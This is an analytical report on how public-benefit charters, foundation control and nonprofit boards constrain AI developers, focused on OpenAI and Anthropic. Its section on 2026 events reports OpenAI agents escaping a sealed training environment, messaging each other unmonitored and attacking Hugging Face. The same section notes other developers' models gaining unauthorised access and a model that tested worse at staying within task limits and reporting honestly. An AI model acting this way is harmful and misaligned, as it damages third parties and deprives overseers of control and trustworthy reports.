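Founders of a company with shareholders can try to protect its mission by making it a public-benefit corporation (PBC), which writes the mission into its charter, or by giving a foundation enough votes to choose the directors. Delaware's PBC law gives directors more freedom to spend money on protecting outsiders but does little to make them do so. Most early benefit corporations failed to publish the reports their states required. Companies controlled by foundations borrow less and last longer than others, but this may be due to the founders who chose that structure rather than the structure itself.

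### What does Delaware law require?

Venture capital firms prefer to invest in companies registered in Delaware, so the state's law matters well outside Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, which dates from 2013, requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document, which shareholders can amend. The definition covers almost any good effect on people other than shareholders, so an AI developer could name scientific progress instead of the prevention of disasters.

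Directors of a public-benefit corporation must balance the public benefit named in its charter with the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects, but the law does not set their relative weights. Directors meet this duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve.

The precaution in the earlier example cost $0.5 billion, saved the developer $0.1 billion, and was worth $1 billion to society as a whole. Directors of a PBC who knew those figures could probably either buy the precaution or refuse it without breaking the law.

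An ordinary board already has some of this freedom, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions. It could pay for the precaution if it could plausibly argue that a better reputation would eventually earn back the other $0.4 billion. Its legal position would be weaker if it admitted that shareholders would lose overall. In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) describe an influential view that Delaware law requires ordinary boards to maximise profit for shareholders, though at least one of them disputes it.

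A public-benefit charter probably makes the most difference when a company is for sale. In the *Revlon* case of 1986, Delaware's supreme court held that once the board of an ordinary company has decided to sell control, it must seek the best price for shareholders. The board of a public-benefit corporation can also consider what the buyer would do with the company, although there is little case law on how much weight it can give this.

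| Decision | Ordinary Delaware company | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety that should pay off eventually | Allowed | Allowed |
| Spending on safety that will cost shareholders money overall | Legally doubtful | Allowed |
| Weighing the interests of people the company affects | Optional | Compulsory |
| Putting safety ahead of profit | Optional, within the limits above | Optional |
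| Telling shareholders about progress on a public benefit | Optional | Compulsory, at least every two years |

### Who can enforce the charter?

The people a PBC is supposed to benefit cannot sue it for balancing badly, because its directors owe them no duty under the charter. Only shareholders can bring such a case, and only if they hold at least 2% of the shares between them. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. For a company worth $10 billion, the minimum stake is therefore

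before listing: 2% × $10 billion = $200 million

after listing: $2 million

So a stock listing, which might put managers under more pressure to neglect safety, also allows many more investors to challenge them.

Lawsuits over the balancing duty are hard to win. Directors without a conflict of interest who fail to balance properly are not treated as having acted in bad faith or disloyally, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. Delaware companies can exempt their directors from paying damages for most other failings, so Dorff and colleagues conclude that a board could ignore the duty at little financial risk. Owning shares does not by itself create a conflict, and a director who stands to gain from an early release can usually still vote on it.

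The report to shareholders is also a weak check. It must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, facts about the results, and an assessment of success. But the board chooses the objectives and standards itself, and the company need not publish the report or have an outsider review it unless its own rules require that.

Shareholders can also vote to give up public-benefit status. In 2020 Delaware reduced the vote needed to become a PBC from two-thirds of the shares to a majority, and the law no longer sets a special threshold for giving up the status. As with an ordinary amendment to the certificate, the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares must approve it, unless the company has set itself a higher bar. The legal scholars Fisch and Solomon argue that this freedom to leave calls the form's value into question. xAI,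 which began as a Nevada benefit corporation, gave up the status in 2024.

### Do benefit corporations behave differently?

*A Strong First Step* (2026), a defence of the public-benefit corporation, argues that boards which take the balancing duty seriously will consider all the costs and benefits of a decision, not only its effect on profit. This argument does not show how many boards take the duty seriously.

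One early test was whether companies obeyed reporting rules. Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, studied benefit corporations, close relatives of the PBC, in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. These states were stricter than Delaware, requiring companies to report every year and make the report public. In July 2014 Murray looked for reports from 123 companies that had become benefit corporations by the end of 2012. He found reports for only eight of the 100 that were still active. He had expected to find them for 30% to 60%.

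The true reporting rate may have been slightly higher, because 22 companies had no website and did not answer Murray's messages. Excluding them raises the rate to about 10%. Murray contacted companies within a single week so that they could not hear about the study and quickly write a report. One company with no report explained that it had no revenue yet, although the law made no exception for that. Most states set no specific penalty for failing to report.

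These were young companies, and Murray thought compliance was already improving, partly because he had been discussing his results. A large AI developer with a legal department would probably file its reports. In *Benefit Corporations* (2019), Wilburn and Wilburn note that more than half of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, publish reports on social responsibility. Nearly all of those companies lack a public-benefit charter, so size and outside attention may increase openness more than a charter does.

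Profit-seeking investors should avoid companies they expect to give up a lot of profit, so their investments are indirect evidence of how public-benefit corporations behave. Dorff and colleagues found 295 Delaware public-benefit corporations that together raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds between 2013 and 2019. Nine of the ten investors whose funding rounds had the largest combined value were conventional profit-seeking firms, such as Google Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz.

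But PBCs raised less per round, with a median of $2 million compared with $2.9 million for ordinary companies with similar investors. The gap was small in early rounds but much wider in later ones, where the median was $5 million for PBCs and $21 million for ordinary companies. Investors may have been limiting their exposure to an unfamiliar legal form, or PBCs may have been in businesses that need less capital. Adjusting for industry, age and stage of funding did not remove the overall difference.

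Critics suspect PBCs of "purpose washing", which means advertising a social purpose while pursuing profit as usual. Dorff and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data whether this was happening. PBCs that sold to consumers raised about $13.7 million on average, compared with $6.6 million for those that did not, which might suggest that investors valued the label for its marketing appeal. But if the consumer group included the insurer Lemonade, which raised $480 million, the average for the rest of that group was $8.7 million.

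They also suggest that investors may tolerate a social purpose because it is often cheap. Warby Parker, which is not a PBC, donates a pair of glasses for each pair it sells, but the donated pairs cost less to make. Delaying an AI model by several months could cost far more, and investors who accept a shoe company's promise to be carbon-neutral may not accept such a delay.

Neither the missing reports nor the investment figures show whether PBCs injure fewer people, pollute less or have safer products than similar ordinary companies. In 2021 Dorff and colleagues knew of no empirical study that tested the competing claims about how being a PBC affects a company's conduct. A good test would follow companies before and after they adopted the charter, as researchers did with hospitals that changed owners. Without such a test, we have no measured effect on safety to apply to AI.

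### Companies that foundations control

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business. Usually the founder gives it shares irrevocably, along with a charter that obliges its board to look after the company. The board typically chooses its own successors. Nobody owns the foundation, so nobody can demand its profits or force a sale to cash out. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg for more than 140 years, and another Danish foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes weight-loss drugs. According to an early version of Schroeder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, such foundations accounted for about 40% of the value of Denmark's stock market at the end of 2020.

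*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with tens of thousands of others from 2003 to 2012.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Adjusted gap with all others | Adjusted gap with family-owned companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' capital as a share of assets | 52% | 42% | +11 points | +6 points |
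| Index of long-term behaviour (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 | +0.012 | +0.010 |
| Top managers leaving per company each year | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% | — | — |

*The adjusted gaps take account of size, profitability, industry and year. For departures, they also take account of the number of managers.*

The clearest difference is that foundation-owned companies relied less on debt and financed more of their assets with their owners' money, which makes them better able to survive a bad year. Lower debt might also improve safety, since Cohn and Wardlaw found that injury rates rose with debt, but Thomsen and colleagues did not study accidents.

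The survival figures make foundation-owned companies look more durable than they are. A founder might typically set up a foundation about 30 years after starting the company, so businesses that failed young never joined the group. Starting the comparison at age 30 reduces this problem. By age 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others. Some of those disappearances were takeovers, which foundations rarely allow, so the gap does not show that foundation-owned businesses were that much healthier. After adjusting for other differences, Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies were no less likely than family-owned ones to close or be taken over.

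The evidence that foundation-owned companies have a longer time horizon is weaker. The index combines scores for financing, treatment of employees and investment, and foundation-owned companies did consistently better only on financing. On investment they scored about the same as family-owned companies and lower than other large companies. Under Stein's theory, companies that don't have to please the stock market should invest more for the long term. But the investment measure was crude, because it recorded only whether a company reported any research spending, not how much.

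Foundations were not especially patient with poor managers either. After a company made a loss, its managers were more likely to leave if a foundation owned it than if a family did, perhaps because families find it hard to dismiss their relatives.

### Do these companies treat outsiders better?

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings come closer to measuring how companies treat outsiders. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), by Schröder and Thomsen, found that listed foundation-owned companies had higher ESG scores between 2003 and 2020 than companies of similar size in the same industry. The gap was largest for environmental and social performance.

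During the 2008 financial crisis, foundation-owned companies maintained their scores while others cut back, according to *Research*, Copenhagen Business School's summary of the findings. Listed coal mines, by contrast, had more safety violations after coal prices fell. If foundations do protect such spending in bad years, they address one of the main dangers of a stock listing.

Companies owned by charitable foundations also tended to score higher than those owned by foundations that support a family. Both kinds of foundation are stable owners, so this suggests that an owner's purpose matters as well as its stability.

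But ESG scores, like the environmental scores that Hsu and colleagues used, are an imperfect guide to harm. In the early version of the study, foundation-owned companies did better than family-owned companies but only "no worse" than investor-owned ones, so the comparison with investor-owned companies seems to depend on the data or methods. In *Response*, Eldar and Ørberg debate with Schröder and Thomsen over the limits of using ESG scores to judge nonprofit control.

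Foundation ownership does not seem to make companies unprofitable, as some economists would expect of an owner with no personal stake in profits. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) found that foundation-owned listed companies performed at least as well financially as similar companies. Among foundation-owned companies, unlisted ones invested more and were more profitable than listed ones. Schröder and Thomsen suspect that outside shareholders' demand for short-term earnings weakens the foundation's influence. If they are right, a foundation that controls an AI developer could lose influence by listing the developer's shares.

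All these comparisons share a serious weakness, because founders decide whether to give their companies to a foundation. A cautious founder with a solid business may be more likely to do so, in which case foundation ownership did not cause the caution. Thomsen and colleagues think such selection is "very likely", and Schröder and Thomsen call the choice "clearly non-random". Foundations seldom sell, so there are few changes of ownership to study. Much of the research also received funding from Danish foundations, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. Independent replication would therefore be useful, although the funding does not make the results wrong.

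Even if the effects are real, they may not carry over to AI. Most industrial foundations mainly aim to preserve the company. At a brewery, that aim encourages low debt and patience, but at an AI developer whose managers believe the company would not survive falling behind, it might lead the foundation to favour moving faster.

### Why a controlling owner can do more than a charter

In the earlier example, the developer buys the precaution only if those in control care enough about other people's losses. A PBC charter allows directors to care that much, but shareholders who care only about profit can vote those directors out or drop the charter. Dorff and colleagues report that Fisch and Solomon expect PBCs to act much like ordinary companies because shareholders keep the same powers.

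A controlling foundation can choose directors who care about outsiders and keep them in office when other shareholders object. It can also remove a board it disagrees with. In late 2025 most of Novo Nordisk's directors stepped down after a dispute with its controlling foundation over who should sit on the board. The foundation was unhappy with the company's response to competition in the American market for weight-loss drugs, so the episode is evidence of the foundation's power but not of any special concern for safety.

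A public-benefit charter and a controlling foundation can strengthen each other. Directors chosen by a foundation still owe duties to the other shareholders, who might sue an ordinary company for knowingly giving up their profits. The charter gives those directors a defence against such a suit. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine a public-benefit charter with a body that can appoint most of the board.

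Leading AI developers rely more heavily on outside investors than the Danish foundation-owned companies do. Thomsen and colleagues think that foundation ownership suits companies that can finance much of their growth from their own cash flow, because selling new shares dilutes the foundation's stake. The OpenAI Foundation has special rights to appoint directors, so shareholders can't outvote it on those appointments, but investors can still refuse to provide more money. A foundation whose company needs another funding round may therefore hesitate to use its powers, even if nobody can take them away.

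## What has nonprofit control done at OpenAI?

A charity has controlled OpenAI since 2015, through three legal forms, which is the longest record of nonprofit control among the leading AI developers. The results are mixed. The nonprofit's safety committee has formally asked OpenAI to delay two models, and the committee's chair says nobody resisted. But after the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, staff and Microsoft helped get him reinstated within days. In 2025 the nonprofit kept control of the company only after two state attorneys general intervened. Managers, staff and outsiders visibly shaped events during the safety crises of 2026, but the nonprofit's role in them is mostly unknown.

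### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a tax-exempt charity that depended on donations, many of them from Elon Musk. It had no shareholders, and its board could overrule or dismiss any manager. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, explains that usually only a director or the state attorney general can sue if the board of such a charity neglects the charity's purpose.

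Donations could not cover the cost of competing in AI, so in 2019 OpenAI set up for-profit subsidiaries, moved its staff into them and sold stakes to investors. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. The cap was so loose that, at the highest multiple, Microsoft could have earned $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion before reaching it. The nonprofit board still controlled the whole business and kept the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

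In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Under the plan, a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold a minority stake and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, reviewed the plan because they have a duty to protect charities' assets. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge after "engagement and prompting" from the two offices. The restructuring closed in October 2025, and the nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

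| Structure | Limit on investors' returns | Who can overrule management | Who can act if the board neglects the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 2015–2019 | No investors | Nonprofit board | Attorneys general |
| Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Up to 100 times the investment | Nonprofit board | Attorneys general |
| Proposal of December 2024 | None | The PBC's board, without nonprofit control | Shareholders |
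| PBC under the Foundation, since October 2025 | None | The PBC's board, which the Foundation appoints; the Foundation's safety committee on safety and security | Attorneys general |

When OpenAI made the 2024 proposal, the nonprofit's directors still controlled the company and could have blocked it. But public officials did more than the directors to prevent the kind of conversion that Glaeser and Shleifer warned about.

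### What did the attorneys general secure?

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main terms, and Delaware secured similar ones. The Foundation can appoint the directors of the business because it holds a special class of stock, Class N. Its 26% stake is separate and was worth about $130 billion at the time. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would take the company's value from about $500 billion to roughly $5 trillion.

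Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but they can remove some. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee, points out that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can dismiss a director, although the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against a removal, the share of other investors' votes needed is

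66.7% ÷ 74% ≈ 90%

Bracy and Aguilar (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. After such a sale, however, two-thirds of the votes would be enough to remove a director the Foundation supported.

The most unusual term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Unlike the directors of an ordinary PBC, they could not cite the cost to shareholders as a reason to refuse the $0.5 billion precaution in the earlier example.

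The directors would still have some discretion. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so a director who sincerely believes that humanity will do best if OpenAI builds it first could put speed ahead of a precaution. OpenAI has also not said publicly which decisions it counts as matters of safety and security.

The agreement confirms that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. It also requires a contract, which is not public, that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend all PBC board meetings and see the board's information, but he may not be a PBC director.

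All of this can be revoked, and the Foundation's board could give up the Class N stock. The Foundation must, though, give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a material cut in its rights, which would at least give the state time to go to court. The warrant is another weakness. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution.

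### Who reversed the dismissal of Sam Altman?

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff threatened in large numbers to leave for Microsoft, which promised them all jobs and played a central part in negotiating his return. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Staff and Microsoft could make the decision too damaging for the directors to keep, and nobody used a legal power to overrule the board. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and supplied its computing power. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

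Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, led to the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Both accounts could be true, because a board that cannot rely on what the chief executive says will struggle to oversee anything, including risk.

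The episode is therefore weak evidence of how the board would have handled a dangerous model. It is better evidence that the board could not sustain a very unpopular decision, though this may not apply to smaller decisions. Staff who would resign over the loss of a popular chief executive might accept a month's delay to a product.

### Why might staff and investors pull OpenAI back towards profit?

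The Harvard Law Review chapter argues from the events of 2023 that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their missions from the wrong people. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who call the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments "amoral drift."

A bidder may offer a high price for a clean company because it plans to raise profits by polluting. Shareholders who dislike pollution may still sell, because each holds too few shares to affect the outcome and so doesn't feel responsible for it. Managers who want to keep their jobs may start polluting first, leaving the bidder nothing to gain. The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

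But AI start-ups also pay their engineers and suppliers partly in shares, because both are scarce and the start-ups have too little cash to pay them in full. An employee on a fixed salary has reason to prefer a stable employer. An employee with a large shareholding has more to gain from a risky strategy, and can do the company far more damage by leaving than an ordinary shareholder could. The chapter calls such employees and suppliers "superstakeholders".

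OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, outside investors began to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. In February 2024, with Altman back, OpenAI closed a sale of staff shares that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

This shows that staff had a financial motive, but not that they acted on it. They may have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at how the board behaved. The chapter describes its account of the board's defeat as partly speculation. Some OpenAI staff have since pushed for more caution, by raising concerns about a model close to release or by resigning over safety. The argument is better at explaining why staff can defeat a board than at predicting what they will want.

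Both of the chapter's possible remedies have problems. A developer could award staff more shares if it met safety targets, but someone would have to measure safety, and such awards typically pay out after three years, perhaps long before the harm appears. It could also raise cash to pay staff and suppliers by selling bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept to its mission, but few investors would want to buy them. OpenAI's 2025 agreements include neither remedy. They make it hard for shareholders to outvote the Foundation, but they do nothing to stop staff from walking out or a supplier from withholding computing power.

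### Who made the decisions in 2026?

The best evidence that the nonprofit has changed what OpenAI does is testimony in a lawsuit Musk brought. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter told the court in May that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. At other times, it had caused delays by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

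The public does not know which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. The committee existed before the restructuring, so the requests may not be a test of the 2025 terms. They also came before all the events below.

| Event in 2026 | Who appears to have decided | Role of the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Tests continued before the attack on Hugging Face, June–July | Staff and management | Unknown |
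| Pauses in training, July–August | Management, after the attack and under political pressure | Unknown |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Management, after researchers raised concerns | Unknown |
| Resignation of the lead author of the safety reports, by October | The author himself | None visible |

**The Hugging Face incident.** In May, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be sealed. Staff noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand how serious this was. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one evaluation and advised that it did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later.

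The agents then got out again. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over a weekend, carrying out more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running them on these evaluations.

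Staff and managers decided to continue, and the victim revealed the attack. It is not known whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in 2026, so OpenAI's structure alone does not explain such incidents. Not For Private Gain does, however, describe OpenAI's incident as the most serious.

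After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored this access in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. New monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

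These precautions were expensive. OpenAI attributed them to the attack and to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Its account does not mention the board or the safety committee. OpenAI also faced outside pressure, including a threat of Senate action from Bernie Sanders, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). It is impossible to tell how much each of these mattered.

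The precautions also came late. In its safety framework, OpenAI promised an update before any model reached a critical level of capability, but Not For Private Gain found that the company had not made one when it designated Astra as critical. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some of their work but neither was stopping.

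By September, Altman was telling staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connects this change to resignations, public warnings from former researchers and the disclosures about the company's agents. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

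**The shelved model.** On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that one tested whether the model stayed within the limits of an authorised task and the other tested how it reported what it had done.

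This is the clearest public case of OpenAI giving up a planned product for safety. It shows that internal tests could stop a release, but not whether the committee asked for that decision or would have insisted on it if management had disagreed. The sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson knew the company's safety work well, so his departure is a warning, but one person's judgment cannot establish how careful the company is. His departure also shows a limit of staff pressure, since employees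 who resign can no longer object from inside.

### Is the Foundation's control real?

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went too far when, as the restructuring closed, he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Inquirer (2025)). The board had dismissed Altman, though it could not keep him out, and Kolter has since testified to the two requests for delay.

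Critics have a better case about the overlap between the two boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by campaigners one year after the agreements, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business, so if the Foundation used its power to dismiss the directors of the business, it would mostly be removing its own directors from that board.

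The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face incident and about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent director. His appointment satisfied the agreement, and he can observe meetings of the commercial board. But the other nine directors could outvote him and Kolter.

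Some directors also have a personal interest in OpenAI's contracts. The report card cites a $20 billion deal with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Their shareholdings are evidence of a conflict of interest, but they don't show that it has affected any safety decision. Ellen Aprill, the specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" for directors who serve on both boards.

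The committee may also lack the means to use its powers. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Part-time directors who rely on managers for information can only stop what those managers tell them about. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, even some of the staff who saw the warning signs misjudged them.

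Critics have also emphasized a change in the wording of OpenAI's mission statement. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the statement in its latest tax filing, and *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the same edit reduced several sentences to one. The edit is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves, although it looks like mission drift. The filing covers 2024, and the 2025 agreements imposed specific safety duties that matter more than the wording of the filing.

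Supporters of the final terms mostly compare them with what OpenAI first proposed. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement called them "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, and Aprill also considers them stronger than earlier proposals. But the same statement called them a significant downgrade from OpenAI's previous structure.

Both judgments are reasonable because they use different starting points. Under the capped-profit structure, the Foundation had control over ordinary business decisions, a claim to all profits above the cap and the right to govern AGI. It has lost all three and in return has a much larger ordinary stake, up from a reported 2%. Outsiders now have more ways to check that nonprofit control exists, because the attorneys general have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings with the company's leaders. Previously, they could rely only on general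 charity law.

### The stock offering, the investigations and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI had filed its first paperwork for a stock market listing by July 2026, and reports suggest that it plans to list in 2027 or sooner. The Class N stock would let the Foundation keep choosing the directors after the listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm this and to say whether the safety committee's contract would also survive. Even if the Foundation keeps this right and the contract stays in force, Schröder and Thomsen's research on Danish companies suggests that pressure from outside shareholders could weaken the Foundation's influence.

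Bracy reported in July that California's attorney general had confirmed, in response to a records request, that the office was investigating OpenAI. The office has since said it is also investigating the Hugging Face incident. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. These inquiries could reveal what the safety committee knew before the attack.

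Musk, who now owns a competing developer, sued in 2024 and accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. The case went to trial in a federal court in California in 2026 but had not changed OpenAI's structure by November, when Stokel-Walker wrote that the Foundation could still appoint and remove every director.

The trial has nevertheless given outsiders some of their best information about how that structure works, including Kolter's account of the two delays. The 2025 agreements require OpenAI to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but they do not require it to disclose which models the committee has delayed, or why.

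## What have the trust and the public-benefit charter done at Anthropic?

Anthropic has a public-benefit charter and a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can choose four of its seven directors, but employees can overrule the trust's choice for one of those four seats, and the trust has no general power to stop a release. Anthropic's conduct since 2023 has been mixed. It has loosened an early commitment to pause training, and an outside review found serious gaps in its case that its models are safe. It has also delayed its next model, although no incident forced it to. The founders' views could explain all of this, so it is hard to tell whether the trust or the charter made any difference.

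### Who controls the board?

The trust holds a single share, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove directors but not vote on other shareholder matters. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, describes a limit on the trust's power over one of its four seats. If the trust appoints this "designated" director, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees.

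| Seats | Who chooses the director | Check on that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | No employee vote |
| One, the designated seat | The trust | The nominating committee can refuse, and employees then decide |
| Three | General shareholder vote, in which the founders hold 50.1% | If the founders cannot form a majority among themselves, their votes follow those of ordinary shareholders |

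Without the designated seat, the trust is guaranteed the choice of only three of the seven directors, the same number as the founders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders also have a say in whether employees can vote. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL, explains that Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies allowed Anthropic to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee.

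Employees vote with a special class of shares that has no financial value and that founders cannot hold. But many employees also own ordinary shares, so the concern in the Harvard Law Review chapter about staff with a lot of money at stake also applies here. They might vote for a director who would allow a lucrative release, or for someone who would stop a dangerous release.

The trust, created in 2023, has had little time to use a majority on Anthropic's board. According to Anthropic, directors chosen by the trust first made up most of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, stepped down the following month, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break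 a tie under the charter then in force, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but it did not do so for at least five months. It may have struggled to find the right person.

The founders' position is more secure for now. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve the founders' special share. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic can issue more ordinary shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. Once most of the founders have left and their share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. This makes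 a hostile takeover harder because a bidder cannot replace the whole board at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

### What if the trustees object to a release?

Suppose management wants to release a powerful new model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The safety framework requires the trust's approval if management relies on a comparison with rivals' models. The trustees have the most direct power in that case, because they could refuse. However, the company wrote that rule itself, and a safety framework is easier to change than a charter.

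If management makes its case on other grounds, the trustees have no veto. Popular AI notes that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. This seems to conflict with a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which described the trust as able to block important decisions. The article came out a few days before the prospectus, when the trust's terms were still secret. The two accounts are compatible if "block" means acting through directors. The charter that loops examined required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably to give the trust time to act through directors.

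The trustees would therefore start by giving advice, then try to persuade the directors they had appointed. Those directors do not have to obey, since they owe duties to the company, and they might judge that the model's benefits outweigh its dangers. But if four of them agreed with the trustees, they could order management to hold the model back, and dismiss the chief executive if he refused.

If the directors sided with management, the trust could replace three of them with people who opposed the release. The three directors elected by shareholders and the designated director could still outvote the new directors four to three. To win the vote, the trustees would also have to replace the designated director, which would probably mean persuading the nominating committee or a majority of employees.

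In one respect, this vote formalizes the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023, when they defeated the board by threatening to leave. A vote would at least let the trustees find out where employees stood before a crisis, though employees who lost could still resign.

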